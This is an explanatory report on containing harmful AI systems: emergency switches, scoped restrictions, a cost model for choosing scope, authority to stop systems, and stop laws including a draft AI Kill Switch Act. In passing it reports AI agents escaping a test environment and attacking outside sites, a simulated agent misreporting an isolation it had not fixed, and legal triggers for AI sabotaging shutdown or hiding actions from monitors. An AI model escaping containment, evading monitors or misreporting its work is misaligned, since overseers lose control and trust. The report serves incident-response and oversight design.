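By spring 2026, Cloudflare had finished repairs that it says would have prevented both outages. Its *Code Orange* describes a system that releases most settings changes in stages, monitors for errors and reverses a bad change automatically. If a server receives settings it can't read, it keeps the old ones where possible. Otherwise it lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what engineers chose for each service.

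Cloudflare also uses its own security products to protect its internal tools, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the systems they needed to fix the network. The company built backup ways to log in to 18 important services. After smaller exercises, more than 200 staff practised its emergency procedures on April 7.

The repairs caused another outage before they were finished. On February 20, Cloudflare deployed an automatic task to replace the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to announce. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter's name without a value. The database treated this as a request for all blocks, and the task began deleting them.

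Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that about 1,100 address blocks disappeared, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The task worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it 50 minutes after the damage began, before it reached the rest. Full recovery took just over six hours because some customers had lost their settings as well as their addresses. The company planned an automatic breaker to halt changes that are too fast or too broad.

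A blank value is especially dangerous in a restriction. If a responder leaves the tenant field empty, one system might match no tenants and let the harm continue, while another might treat the blank as "any" and suspend all 400. The enforcement point should reject a restriction with a blank field and require the responder to type "any" to select every tenant. It could also show her how many tenants the rule covers before she confirms it.

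### When emergency speed conflicts with gradual change

The usual protection against a bad setting is to release changes slowly. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon's account of a typical release, which waits at least an hour on the first machine in each stage and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. The release can take "four or five business days", and Amazon sends changes to switches and settings through similar stages. A stop released this slowly could come too late for the broker's agent, which would finish its remaining 1,100 emails in less than four minutes.

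Bypassing the stages by hand is risky too. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists skipping steps through manual emergency workflows as a common mistake. Google's advice on recovery recommends designing systems to go "as quickly as possible", but "guarded by policy". Such a system could change every server in seconds, and the company would decide separately which changes may use that speed.

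A provider can make a switch both fast and safe to use by building it in advance. The code that refuses an email and saves it as a draft goes through the slow release months before anyone needs it, so the responder changes only one value during the incident. Google's red button worked this way. Cloudflare's December switch did too, and it shows that the "off" state needs rehearsal as well as the switch. In a drill, the provider could switch off each capability for a test tenant, check that the agent's requests fail as intended, and then check that the capability works again once restored.

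The provider can also keep a separate channel for emergency restrictions, so that it never rolls out ordinary settings at emergency speed. The channel should accept only a few simple instructions, such as "block this capability for this tenant", and reject new code or large files. It should also work when the normal login system is down. A separate channel costs money and needs its own drills, because a channel that staff use twice a year can break without anyone noticing.

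Even the emergency channel can release a restriction in two steps. Suppose the provider sends it to a few servers and waits three minutes for errors, about as long as Cloudflare took to declare the December incident. If the broker's mailing runs on other servers, the agent sends 900 more emails during the wait. If the provider starts with the servers that handle the broker, it can stop the mailing without that delay and still catch a fault before the restriction reaches everyone else. This works only if the provider knows which servers handle the broker and the broker isn't spread across every server.

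### Cells and shuffle sharding

A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles only some of its customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. A thin software layer, the router, sends each request to the right cell according to a key such as the customer ID. If the provider puts its 400 tenants into ten cells of 40, it can send the restriction on T only to T's cell. If the restriction crashes that cell's software, 39 other tenants lose service instead of 399.

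Cells also make changes easier to test. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* recommends giving each cell a fixed maximum size and releasing new versions to one cell first. Cells don't necessarily need more machines. In AWS's example, an application has 30 hosts both before and after being divided into cells. But each cell has fewer machines to share the load when one fails, so it needs more spare capacity.

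The cells must also be independent. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complicated way of assigning customers to cells merely moves the problem to the service that assigns them, and that calls between cells create dependencies. In Google's outage, Service Control already ran separately in each region, but this did not contain the failure because every region received the same bad policy within seconds.

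Some faults start with a customer rather than the provider. For example, a malformed document from one customer might crash every server that tries to process it. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a cheap way to limit that damage by assigning customers different combinations of servers.

Take eight workers, with two assigned to each tenant. If the provider divides them into four fixed pairs, a tenant that breaks its own pair also disables every other tenant on it, or about 1 in 4. Shuffle sharding allows any two workers to form a pair, so there are (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If the provider spreads its 400 tenants evenly over them, a tenant that breaks its own pair has the following effect on the other 399:

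| Workers shared with the broken pair | Number of pairs | Other tenants, approximately | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 28 | 14 | Lose service |
| One | 12 of 28 | 171 | Can continue on the other worker |
| Neither | 15 of 28 | 214 | Notice nothing |

With fixed pairs, about 99 other tenants would lose service. The improvement depends on the 171 tenants in the middle row, whose software must retry failed requests on the healthy worker. That worker also needs enough spare capacity for the extra requests. Grafana's *Configure shuffle sharding* adds that the method can load some machines more heavily than others.

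The protection improves as the pool of servers grows. Amazon's Route 53, which translates website names into network addresses, assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. There are about 730 billion possible combinations, and Amazon ensures that no two domains share more than two servers.

Shuffle sharding would not have prevented the three outages of 2025. It limits the damage when one customer's requests cause a fault, because those requests reach only that customer's workers. But a bad setting that the provider sends to all eight workers disables all 28 pairs.

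## How should a responder choose the scope while the cause is unknown?

A responder who doesn't know the cause should choose the wider scope when the extra harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the extra disruption. Many restrictions should still start narrow, because a wide one is certain to disrupt legitimate work even if the cause turns out to be narrow. The responder can widen or narrow the restriction as evidence comes in.

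### The case for the narrowest sufficient scope

The usual advice is to impose the smallest restriction that works. It has three premises:

1. The restriction should stop the harm.
2. If several restrictions would stop it, the responder should choose the one that disrupts the least legitimate use.
3. The responder can tell which restrictions would stop it.

A restriction should work and disrupt as little as possible, but early in an incident the responder may not know what would be sufficient.

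Working out an incident's size is often among the hardest parts of a response, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance advises looking for signs of trouble on other possible targets as well as the known ones. If responders skip this or do it superficially, the incident may continue elsewhere unnoticed.

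A restriction that is too narrow can look like a success. If the provider stops the broker's email, the broker's wrong statements stop going out, whatever the cause. But if the cause is a bug in the agent program, other tenants may still be sending wrong statements that their clients haven't complained about yet. A restriction that is too wide is easier to notice, because the customers it blocks will complain.

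### Comparing a narrow and a wide restriction

A simple model can make the choice clearer. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. For each scope s, the responder estimates:

- h, the harm per hour if part of the cause lies outside the restriction;
- c(s), the collateral cost per hour of the restriction;
- p(s), the probability that the restriction covers the whole cause.

The expected loss per hour is then (1 − p(s)) × h + c(s). Until the next review, the wide restriction is better when

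(p_wide − p_narrow) × h > c_wide − c_narrow.

In the broker's incident, the narrow option is to stop email for tenant T, and the wide option is to stop it for all 400 tenants. The responder makes a rough guess at the probability of each cause:

| Possible cause | Probability | Stopping T's email is enough | Stopping everyone's email is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damaged table in T's database | 45% | Yes | Yes |
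| Instructions planted in one of T's documents | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| A bug in the agent program | 18% | No | Yes |
| A change in the model | 10% | No | Yes |
| A fault that also leaks details through files or chat | 2% | No | No |

This gives p_narrow = 0.70 and p_wide = 0.98.

Suppose the other 399 tenants' agents together send 20,000 emails with personal details every hour. A shared fault would misdirect one in five, and each mistake costs $50 in notices and compensation, so h is $200,000 an hour. Stopping T's email during its renewals costs $2,000 an hour. Stopping the other tenants' email as well costs another $38,000 an hour, or about $95 per tenant, which brings c_wide to $40,000.

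The wide restriction would prevent an extra $56,000 of expected harm per hour (0.28 × $200,000) and cause an extra $38,000 of disruption, so the responder should stop email for everyone. If she were 90% sure that stopping T's email was enough, the wide restriction would prevent only an extra $16,000 of expected harm, and she should leave the other tenants alone. The two options break even when she is 79% sure.

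The time until the next review affects how much a mistake costs, but it doesn't change the comparison, provided harm and disruption both build up steadily. If the next review is in 15 minutes, an unnecessary wide stop wastes $9,500.

### Where the model can mislead

The model treats harm as something that money can offset. But a statement that tells a stranger about a client's illness can't be taken back, and $50 may be far too little for it. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced by the 2025 guidance, has a separate "not recoverable" category for cases such as the publication of stolen data. A responder can allow for this by counting irreversible harm several times over. If she triples h, the break-even rises from 0.79 to about 0.92, so she should stop everyone's email even when she is 90% sure that the problem is confined to T. But she should apply the same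 weighting to the disruption, since a hospital that can't send appointment reminders may also cause irreversible harm.

An attacker can lower p_narrow after the responder has acted. Suppose the responder is 90% sure that stopping T's email covers the cause, but there is a 25% chance that an attacker will notice and quickly switch to another tenant. The probability that the restriction keeps working is then 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and the wide restriction becomes the better choice. OpenAI's agents needed only about a day in July to replace the message board they had lost. If the responder widens the restriction in small steps, an opponent who adapts may have time to prepare for each one.

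Containment can also cause damage. NIST's 2012 guide describes malware that regularly contacts another computer and destroys the data on its host if the contact fails, so disconnecting the host triggers the damage. *MI9* (2025), which proposes a system for governing AI agents while they run, warns that an abrupt shutdown may corrupt an agent's state or trigger unexpected recovery behaviour. The responder should include these risks in c(s), which she may underestimate if she counts only lost business.

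A more practical objection is that nobody can tell 0.70 from 0.90 five minutes into an incident. The provider can make this easier by calculating the break-evens beforehand. For the two email restrictions, they are:

| Harm per hour if the cause extends beyond T | Stop everyone's email if the chance that stopping T's is enough is below |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 22% |
| $100,000 | 60% |
| $200,000 | 79% |
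| $400,000 | 88.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 94% |

The responder then needs only one rough estimate of likelihood. A small error near the break-even point doesn't matter much, because the two choices cost nearly the same there. At 0.75, for example, the wide restriction is better by only $8,000 an hour. A bad estimate of h is more dangerous. If she thinks a shared fault would cost $50,000 an hour and the true figure is $1,000,000, she will probably make the wrong choice even if she has judged the cause well.

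Even with a good estimate, the responder may hesitate, because a wide restriction causes a visible outage to prevent harm that nobody will see. If she waits for permission to impose it, she should stop T's email in the meantime. At p_narrow = 0.70, the wide restriction is better by $18,000 an hour, so waiting half an hour with only the narrow one in place costs about $9,000 in expectation. Waiting with no restriction would also let T's mailing finish.

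The provider can also reduce the damage that a wide stop does. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the damage will be manageable. His examples are shutdowns of power or communications, but the point also applies to ordinary products. The accounting software company Bizzi has designed its product to keep working without AI. According to Bizzi's *Kill-switch and circuit breaker*, customers enter and match invoices by hand while the AI is off, and data continues to flow to their business systems. If a similar fallback halved the cost of stopping everyone's email, from $40,000 to $20,000, the break-even would rise from 0.79 to 0.89. A responder with good fallbacks can therefore justify a wider stop on weaker evidence.

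### Stopping only what the fault has reached

The choice is easier if the system records where the bad data went. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting faults in groups of cooperating agents. Their system records what each agent reads. When an alarm identifies the faulty output, the system uses those records to find and quarantine every task the output has affected.

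They compared this with controls in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. A run counted as clean if no action based on the bad data went through after the alarm.

| Restriction | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Quarantine everything the fault has reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
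| Cut only selected permissions and tasks | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output and were acting on it. The last row comes from a more elaborate version of the system, which looks for the least disruptive set of cuts that separates the bad data from the actions it could affect. For example, it can stop an assistant from operating lamps but let it keep answering questions, though the bad data may make some answers wrong.

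Timing also changed which scope was sufficient. In a smart-home test, a planning agent issued a schedule with a corrupted entry. When the researchers blocked the schedule before the household assistant read it, no wrong lamp commands followed and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. When they blocked it 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, 13 wrong commands went through, as many as with no restriction. If a responder waits to be sure that a narrow restriction is enough, it may no longer be enough by the time she applies it.

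In these comparisons, the alarm correctly identified where the fault began. The broker's provider has only a symptom, a client's complaint. In that case, Zhan and colleagues have the system first trace back through its records to a short list of possible sources, then follow the bad data forward. If the responder can't tell which source on the list is to blame, they must again weigh the higher chance of covering the cause by restricting all of them against the extra work that would disrupt.

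The method needs complete records, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who was trying to evade it. It can also fall behind. When they ran 63 agents across 63 simulated sites, the central program lagged by up to 90 seconds, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. The office assistant's provider could still use the basic idea at a smaller scale by recording which agents have read each table and document. If T's table turned out to be damaged, the provider could hold the work of the agents that had read it and leave T's other agents running.

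A restriction on one agent may also have to apply to the sub-agents it has started. *MI9* describes withdrawing a permission from sub-agents when their parent agent loses it, so that the parent can't get around the restriction by delegating the work.

### Widening and narrowing

A responder who starts with too narrow a restriction learns this only after harm occurs outside it. The first restriction in the Salesloft Drift theft covered only Salesforce, and the company later learned that the attackers had also used stolen email tokens. Starting narrow makes most sense when the harm is slow or reversible and the responder can closely monitor what the restriction doesn't cover.

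Starting with a broad restriction limits harm during the investigation, but it can also hide the fault, because a system that is off produces no new mistakes to study. Saving the system's emails as drafts instead of sending them solves this problem, because staff can look for wrong addresses without exposing anyone's details.

Suppose the responder stops everyone's email, checks one draft from each of ten tenants other than T, and finds all ten correct. If a shared fault misdirects one email in five, the chance of ten correct drafts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This evidence lowers the combined probability of the shared causes from 28% to about 4%. Keeping everyone's email stopped now prevents only about $8,000 of extra harm an hour, so she can restore it for the other 399 tenants. On these assumptions, three correct drafts would have been enough to justify restoring it.

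If the fault affected only one email in a hundred, she would learn very little from ten correct drafts. Before she treats a clean check as evidence, she has to ask whether it would probably have found the fault. Finding a fault is much more informative, because a single draft with the same kind of error from another tenant would make a shared cause very likely.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | Example from the broker's incident |
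|---|---|---|
| Widen | The same harm appears outside the scope | Another tenant's statement has the wrong recipient |
| Widen | The suspected cause is in a shared part | Engineers find a bug in the code that matches names to addresses |
| Widen | Nobody can see what is happening outside the scope | The mail logs don't record recipients |
| Narrow | A check outside the new scope finds nothing and would probably have found the fault | Drafts from other tenants are correct |
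| Narrow | Staff can produce the fault at will and remove it with one change | The mailing works after they repair T's table |

New evidence helps only if someone can act on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a team of AI agents handling a simulated security incident. The agent covering for the team's leader isolated the wrong server. An analyst agent identified the right one and objected, but the covering agent replied that it couldn't authorise a change. The analyst's final record still listed the wrong server as isolated. This is a single simulated case, but people can make the same mistake if the person who reviews the evidence has no power to change the restriction.

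OpenAI replaced its September pause, which had stopped nearly all work with its most capable models, with a narrower restriction on the route that had caused the trouble. When training resumed, it had barred internet access, according to The Straits Times. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but the statement didn't specify what evidence would make it confident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses its test agents had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

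Some companies instead limit the share of traffic their AI handles. Bizzi first checks a repair in a test environment, then restores its AI for 10% of traffic, then 50%, then all of it, and monitors closely for another 24 to 48 hours. This should catch a fault that affects many customers. It could miss a fault that depends on T's data, because a random 10% share would probably leave T out. The provider should test the broker's original mailing before restoring anything, and include T in the first group with sending still set to drafts.

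### Fixed rules for the first response

A company can avoid calculating during an incident by deciding in advance which scope goes with which kind of harm. Bizzi publishes such a policy:

- a confirmed leak between tenants turns off every AI feature for everyone;
- a less severe fault in one feature turns off that feature;
- a customer's request for a pause turns off AI for that customer.

Under the policy, staff start containment without waiting to learn the cause, which they investigate at the same time. The aim is to be able to activate a restriction within minutes of deciding on it.

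Bizzi's rule for leaks between tenants is consistent with the model, because the fault is often in shared code, in which case suspending one tenant is unlikely to be enough, and because the harm may be impossible to undo. But the rule can stop more than necessary. Asana contained its 2025 leak by turning off one server. If the fault was confined to that server, shutting down all of Asana's AI features would have added disruption without protecting anyone further.

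A fixed rule still requires the responder to classify the incident, and the classification can depend on the cause, which she doesn't know. The broker's statements went to strangers, not to another tenant, so Bizzi's policy would probably treat the incident as a fault in one feature and have her turn off email for everyone. If she believed the fault was isolated to T, the policy would also let her turn off AI for T alone. *From Table Stakes to Tabletop*, a guide by the security company Petronella Tech, puts irreversible actions by agents, which would include these emails, in its most serious category. The default response for that category is a "global or scoped stop", which leaves the scope open. For the first 15 minutes, the guide recommends the smallest safe stop within reach, so the responder again has to judge what is safe.

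In NIST's guidance, Nelson and colleagues recommend that each organisation set its own criteria so that people can choose a containment measure more quickly. The criteria might include the importance of the affected system, the effect on data, what is known about the attacker, and how recoverable the damage is. They also suggest considering how long a measure will last, from an emergency fix that staff must remove within hours to a permanent solution. The guidance has no table matching severity to scope. Nelson and colleagues explain that detailed response procedures change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a fixed publication to cover them.

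The 2012 guide gave a more specific list of six criteria for choosing a containment strategy. Three correspond roughly to terms in the model: potential damage (h), the need to keep services available (c), and how fully the strategy works (p). The model omits the other three, which are preserving evidence, the time and resources needed to act, and the duration of the solution. The omitted criteria could change the decision in the broker's case. For example, if fully suspending T deleted the agent's working memory, engineers might lose their best evidence of how it paired names with addresses. Blocking only its email would preserve that evidence.

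A provider could combine the two approaches by using a fixed rule for the first 15 minutes and the break-even table at the first review. The rule would stop email for everyone whenever personal details reach the wrong people and nobody has shown that the fault is confined to one tenant. At the review, the responder would apply the table using what they had learned from the drafts. The provider should check the rule against past incidents, because staff will learn to ignore a default that is usually too wide.

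Gruetzemacher proposes rules for much larger emergencies. His mildest class of measures includes anything up to disrupting a single data centre, so even stopping the office assistant worldwide would belong there. The next class includes cutting networks or shutting down computing clusters, and the most severe includes widespread shutdowns of infrastructure such as electricity. He suggests that a class of measures is justified once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the measures would cause.

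This threshold is easier to use than the model because it doesn't need a probability for each scope, but it leaves out the chance that a narrower measure would be enough. In the broker's example, a shared fault could cause $200,000 of harm an hour and the wide stop costs $40,000. Comparing only these figures would favour the wide stop even if the responder were 90% sure that the problem was confined to T. For the most extreme measures, however, Gruetzemacher also requires very high confidence that the threat is real.

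He also matches the type of response to the cause, using quick-reset breakers for accidents. Against an AI system that is working to undermine human control, he recommends escalating measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He acknowledges that his framework doesn't include a way to tell an accident from an adversary during detection. A responder who can't tell early in an incident can let a breaker trip automatically but require a person to check the evidence before it resets.

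## Who may order a restriction, and at which scope?

People can usually stop only the parts of an AI system that they control. A user can stop her own agent, an administrator can stop her organisation's use, and the provider can stop the service for everyone. Only a few laws let a public authority stop an AI system or service that is already running, and these laws rarely state how long the stop lasts or who may end it.

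### Authority inside organisations

In the case of the office assistant, five parties hold different controls.

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's employee | Her own session and her own mailbox connection | Her colleagues' agents |
| The broker's administrator | Any tool or connector for the broker, or all its use of the assistant | The same fault at other tenants |
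| The provider's on-call engineer | Any scope within the assistant, if company rules allow it | The rented model's servers |
| The company that supplies the model | The model, for this provider or for everyone | Instructions the agent program has already sent on |
| The cloud host | The machines | One tenant on a shared machine |

A company also has to decide who may use the controls it holds. Escalators have the most open rule, since anyone may press the stop button. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove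 that the campaign worked, but people may well need to be told that they are allowed to act. The broker's employee might see the wrong names and do nothing because she assumes that stopping the mailing is somebody else's job.

The case against an open rule is that people misuse it and that a stop can affect bystanders. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. A stopped train also holds up the trains behind it, so on current carriages an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Similarly, an employee using the office assistant could stop her own agent at once, and her report of the problem would go to someone who can order a wider stop.

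After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An employee who sees a hazard can therefore alert someone with the authority to act, but this adds a step at which the warning can fail. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff misread several alarms, and a gas release killed four workers.

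Companies often make a restriction easier to impose than to lift. For example, an engineer may switch off a capability alone but need a colleague's approval to switch it back on. An unnecessary stop usually interrupts service for some hours, while a premature restart can send the wrong statements out again. Lifting a restriction also requires more knowledge, because somebody has to establish that the cause of the problem is gone.

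This rule has drawbacks too. If staff know that restoring email will take all morning, they may hesitate to stop it. A shutdown caused by a false alarm also lasts longer when the only person who can approve the restart is asleep. And the rule depends on "off" being the safer state. If the provider uses an agent to catch fraudulent refunds, switching it off removes a protection, so restoring it should be easier than stopping it.

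If a stop that affects every customer requires two people, the second can catch a typing error, and an angry employee or a thief with one stolen password can't shut down 400 tenants alone. But reaching a second person takes time. In the earlier example, a shared fault caused $200,000 of harm an hour, and stopping everyone's email cost $40,000 an hour. If the responder waits ten minutes for a colleague and the fault is real, the wait causes about $33,000 of harm and saves about $7,000 of disruption. If she instead stops everyone's email on her own for 15 minutes and the alarm is false, her mistake costs $10,000. Even if the colleague recognises every false alarm, requiring two people is worthwhile on these figures only if at least 73% of such alarms are false.

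The provider could let one person stop everything for 15 minutes and require a second person to extend the stop. To prevent abuse, the system could refuse another solo stop from the same person until a colleague has reviewed the first. Two people should approve a stop beforehand if it would be hard to undo, such as one that deletes the agents' working memory, revokes credentials that every customer must then set up again, or cuts off a hospital that has no fallback.

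People who have the authority to order a restriction don't always use it. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Drills may help, because staff who have stopped a test tenant several times will find it less daunting to stop a real one.

The main AI developers publish little about who may order a restriction. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but none to halt a model already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own developers comes closer by requiring them to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step takes to reach every endpoint, but it doesn't require them to build those abilities.

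### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He developed his method on 80 of its 1,480 incidents and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

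In 972 of these, or about 80%, no stop occurred. The other 241 stops came from several kinds of actor:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

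The 80% figure depends partly on what Perez counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. The figure therefore measures how often somebody interrupted a harm in progress, which is harder than preventing another.

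The coders also judged whether a stop had been feasible in each incident, and found none in which it was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system. Perez divides the other 632 into cases where nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop and cases where somebody would first have had to build the technology to do so.

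| Incidents with a missing stop | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agentic systems, all harms | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row overlaps with the others. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend, illustrates missing authority. Researchers and defendants challenged its accuracy and racial bias for years. A court could easily have ignored its scores, but no institution existed to review the program and withdraw it. The mall's robot, by contrast, had no sensor system that could recognise the danger in time.

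These results suggest that different harms need different remedies. Legal authority to stop a system is of little use without a technical way to do it, and the reverse is also true. For agents, the study suggests building the technical means first. But that conclusion rests on only 35 incidents, most involving vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents like the office assistant, which already have several places where an operator can intervene.

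Perez states several other limitations. The database contains only reported incidents, and stops that prevented harm are less likely to appear in it. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. He checked 24 of the harder cases in which they agreed and changed the coding in five. He has no agreement figure for the distinction between missing authority and missing technology.

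Perez classified cases of deepfakes and other harmful content on platforms as lacking legal authority, because he thought the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either, so another researcher could reasonably classify many of these cases as technical. The finding about missing authority is therefore much less certain than the finding that most reported harms ran their course.

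### What existing laws let people stop

In a separate survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies, Perez found seven with binding requirements on stopping. These come from the EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California, and their main provisions apply at different scopes.

| Provision | Who acts | What they may or must stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That system, through a stop function the provider must build | The article sets no threshold |
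| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system (deployer) | Its own use | It has reason to think that use under the provider's instructions may present a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | The system's availability, or its use through a recall | It finds a breach and the operator fails to correct it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability on the EU market | It judges the measure necessary |
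| South Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A service, through an "emergency shutdown" | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Article 12 of the Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | The system, by suspending or recalling it | After a serious incident |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Providers | Illegal content, or one user's access | They find illegal content or unlawful use |
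| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Regulators | The service | The provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious |
| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers | Some functions, or the service | They discover a major security threat |
| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI | Regulators | New registrations, or the service | For a full stop, the provider refuses to correct a breach |

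(California's requirement is much narrower. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours after discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content.)

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27 postponed the EU duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. Until then, providers don't have to build the stop function in Article 14, and deployers don't have the duty in Article 26(5). Article 79 is a separate enforcement power, but national authorities will have fewer breaches to act on until the high-risk duties apply. The delay doesn't cover Article 93, which concerns general-purpose models. A provider that defies a measure under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

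Even when the high-risk duties apply, they may not help in a case like the broker's, because an assistant that mails renewal statements would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, the broker would have to suspend its own use once it had reason to think there was a risk, but the other 399 tenants could keep using the assistant. The broker would also depend on the provider for most of what it knew about the risk. Perez criticises this arrangement because the deployer has to judge the system against instructions the provider writes.

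National authorities can require an operator to withdraw or recall a system, and the EU definition of a recall includes disabling its use. They can't order anyone to press the stop button in Article 14. The operator may have up to 15 working days to comply with a withdrawal or recall order, unless the authority sets a shorter deadline. That is reasonable if a product is missing paperwork, but far too long if an agent can finish sending a mailing in four minutes.

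South Korea's trigger, imminent harm to life or body, is better suited to an emergency. The head of any central agency may send a request to another agency, a provider or a user, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But two agencies could each wait for the other to act, or send conflicting requests to different companies. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities more clearly by requiring companies to act and giving state agencies their own power to require a suspension, but both provisions apply only after a serious incident.

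The Chinese measures distinguish more scopes than the others. A related technical document sets the threshold for suspending a user at entering unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. But Perez notes that these rules serve information control. Although narrow restrictions limit collateral damage, they can still have a bad purpose. A government that can order companies to block particular content or users can silence critics without the protests that closing a whole service might bring.

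No provision in the table mentions connectors, so a responder who needs to cut an agent's link to a customer database must rely on the contract, the outside service's own rules or a broader legal power.

American law has no general power of this kind. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents, and to notify an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the authority receiving a report the power to stop the system, which is why the government relied on export controls when it acted against Anthropic in June.

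### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create such a power. The July 13 draft published by its sponsor covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A system is covered only if the company offers it to others through a hosted service or similar link and, together with its affiliates, earns at least $500 million a year from such technology. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

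Covered companies would have to maintain four abilities, which differ in scope.

| Ability | Scope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | The model, for everyone | The agent program may still carry out instructions it has received |
| Terminate user access | Users, though the text doesn't say whether all or some | The company itself could keep running the model |
| Suspend an account, user or use pattern | One customer, one person, or a kind of request | A pattern may have no recorded scope key |
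| Shut the technology down | The whole system | The bill doesn't define a shutdown or give an order for its steps |

The third ability is the most useful for limiting disruption. The company or the Secretary could identify an account or pattern as posing a risk, and the company would have to be able to suspend it. The company needs only an ID to suspend an account, but to suspend a pattern such as "requests that look for flaws in power-grid software", it would need a classifier, which would miss some of those requests and wrongly refuse others that don't fit the pattern.

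The Secretary could order a company to use these abilities only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
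- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Two of these triggers, concealment and loss of control, require no actual damage, so a model that hid one trivial action from a monitor could trigger the power, just as ten deaths could. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident. However, a responder who saw a disaster coming would have to wait until one of the triggers had occurred.

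The bill also excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense for tests that provoke a model to misbehave in a sealed environment. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, after escaping the environment meant to contain them. Lawyers could argue either that the attack was no longer part of the test or that the exclusion covers everything the test led to. Congress could resolve this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

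Lieu cites the June action against Anthropic as evidence for the bill, because the government had no graduated options and had to improvise with a trade measure. He is right that the measure was crude, but his bill might not have authorised a better one. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that doesn't clearly fall into any of the four categories. The bill would require the Secretary to *consider* making companies able to slow a system down, disable one capability or switch to an earlier version when there is a credible risk of an incident. Those steps would be more proportionate, but the emergency power would still begin only after an incident.

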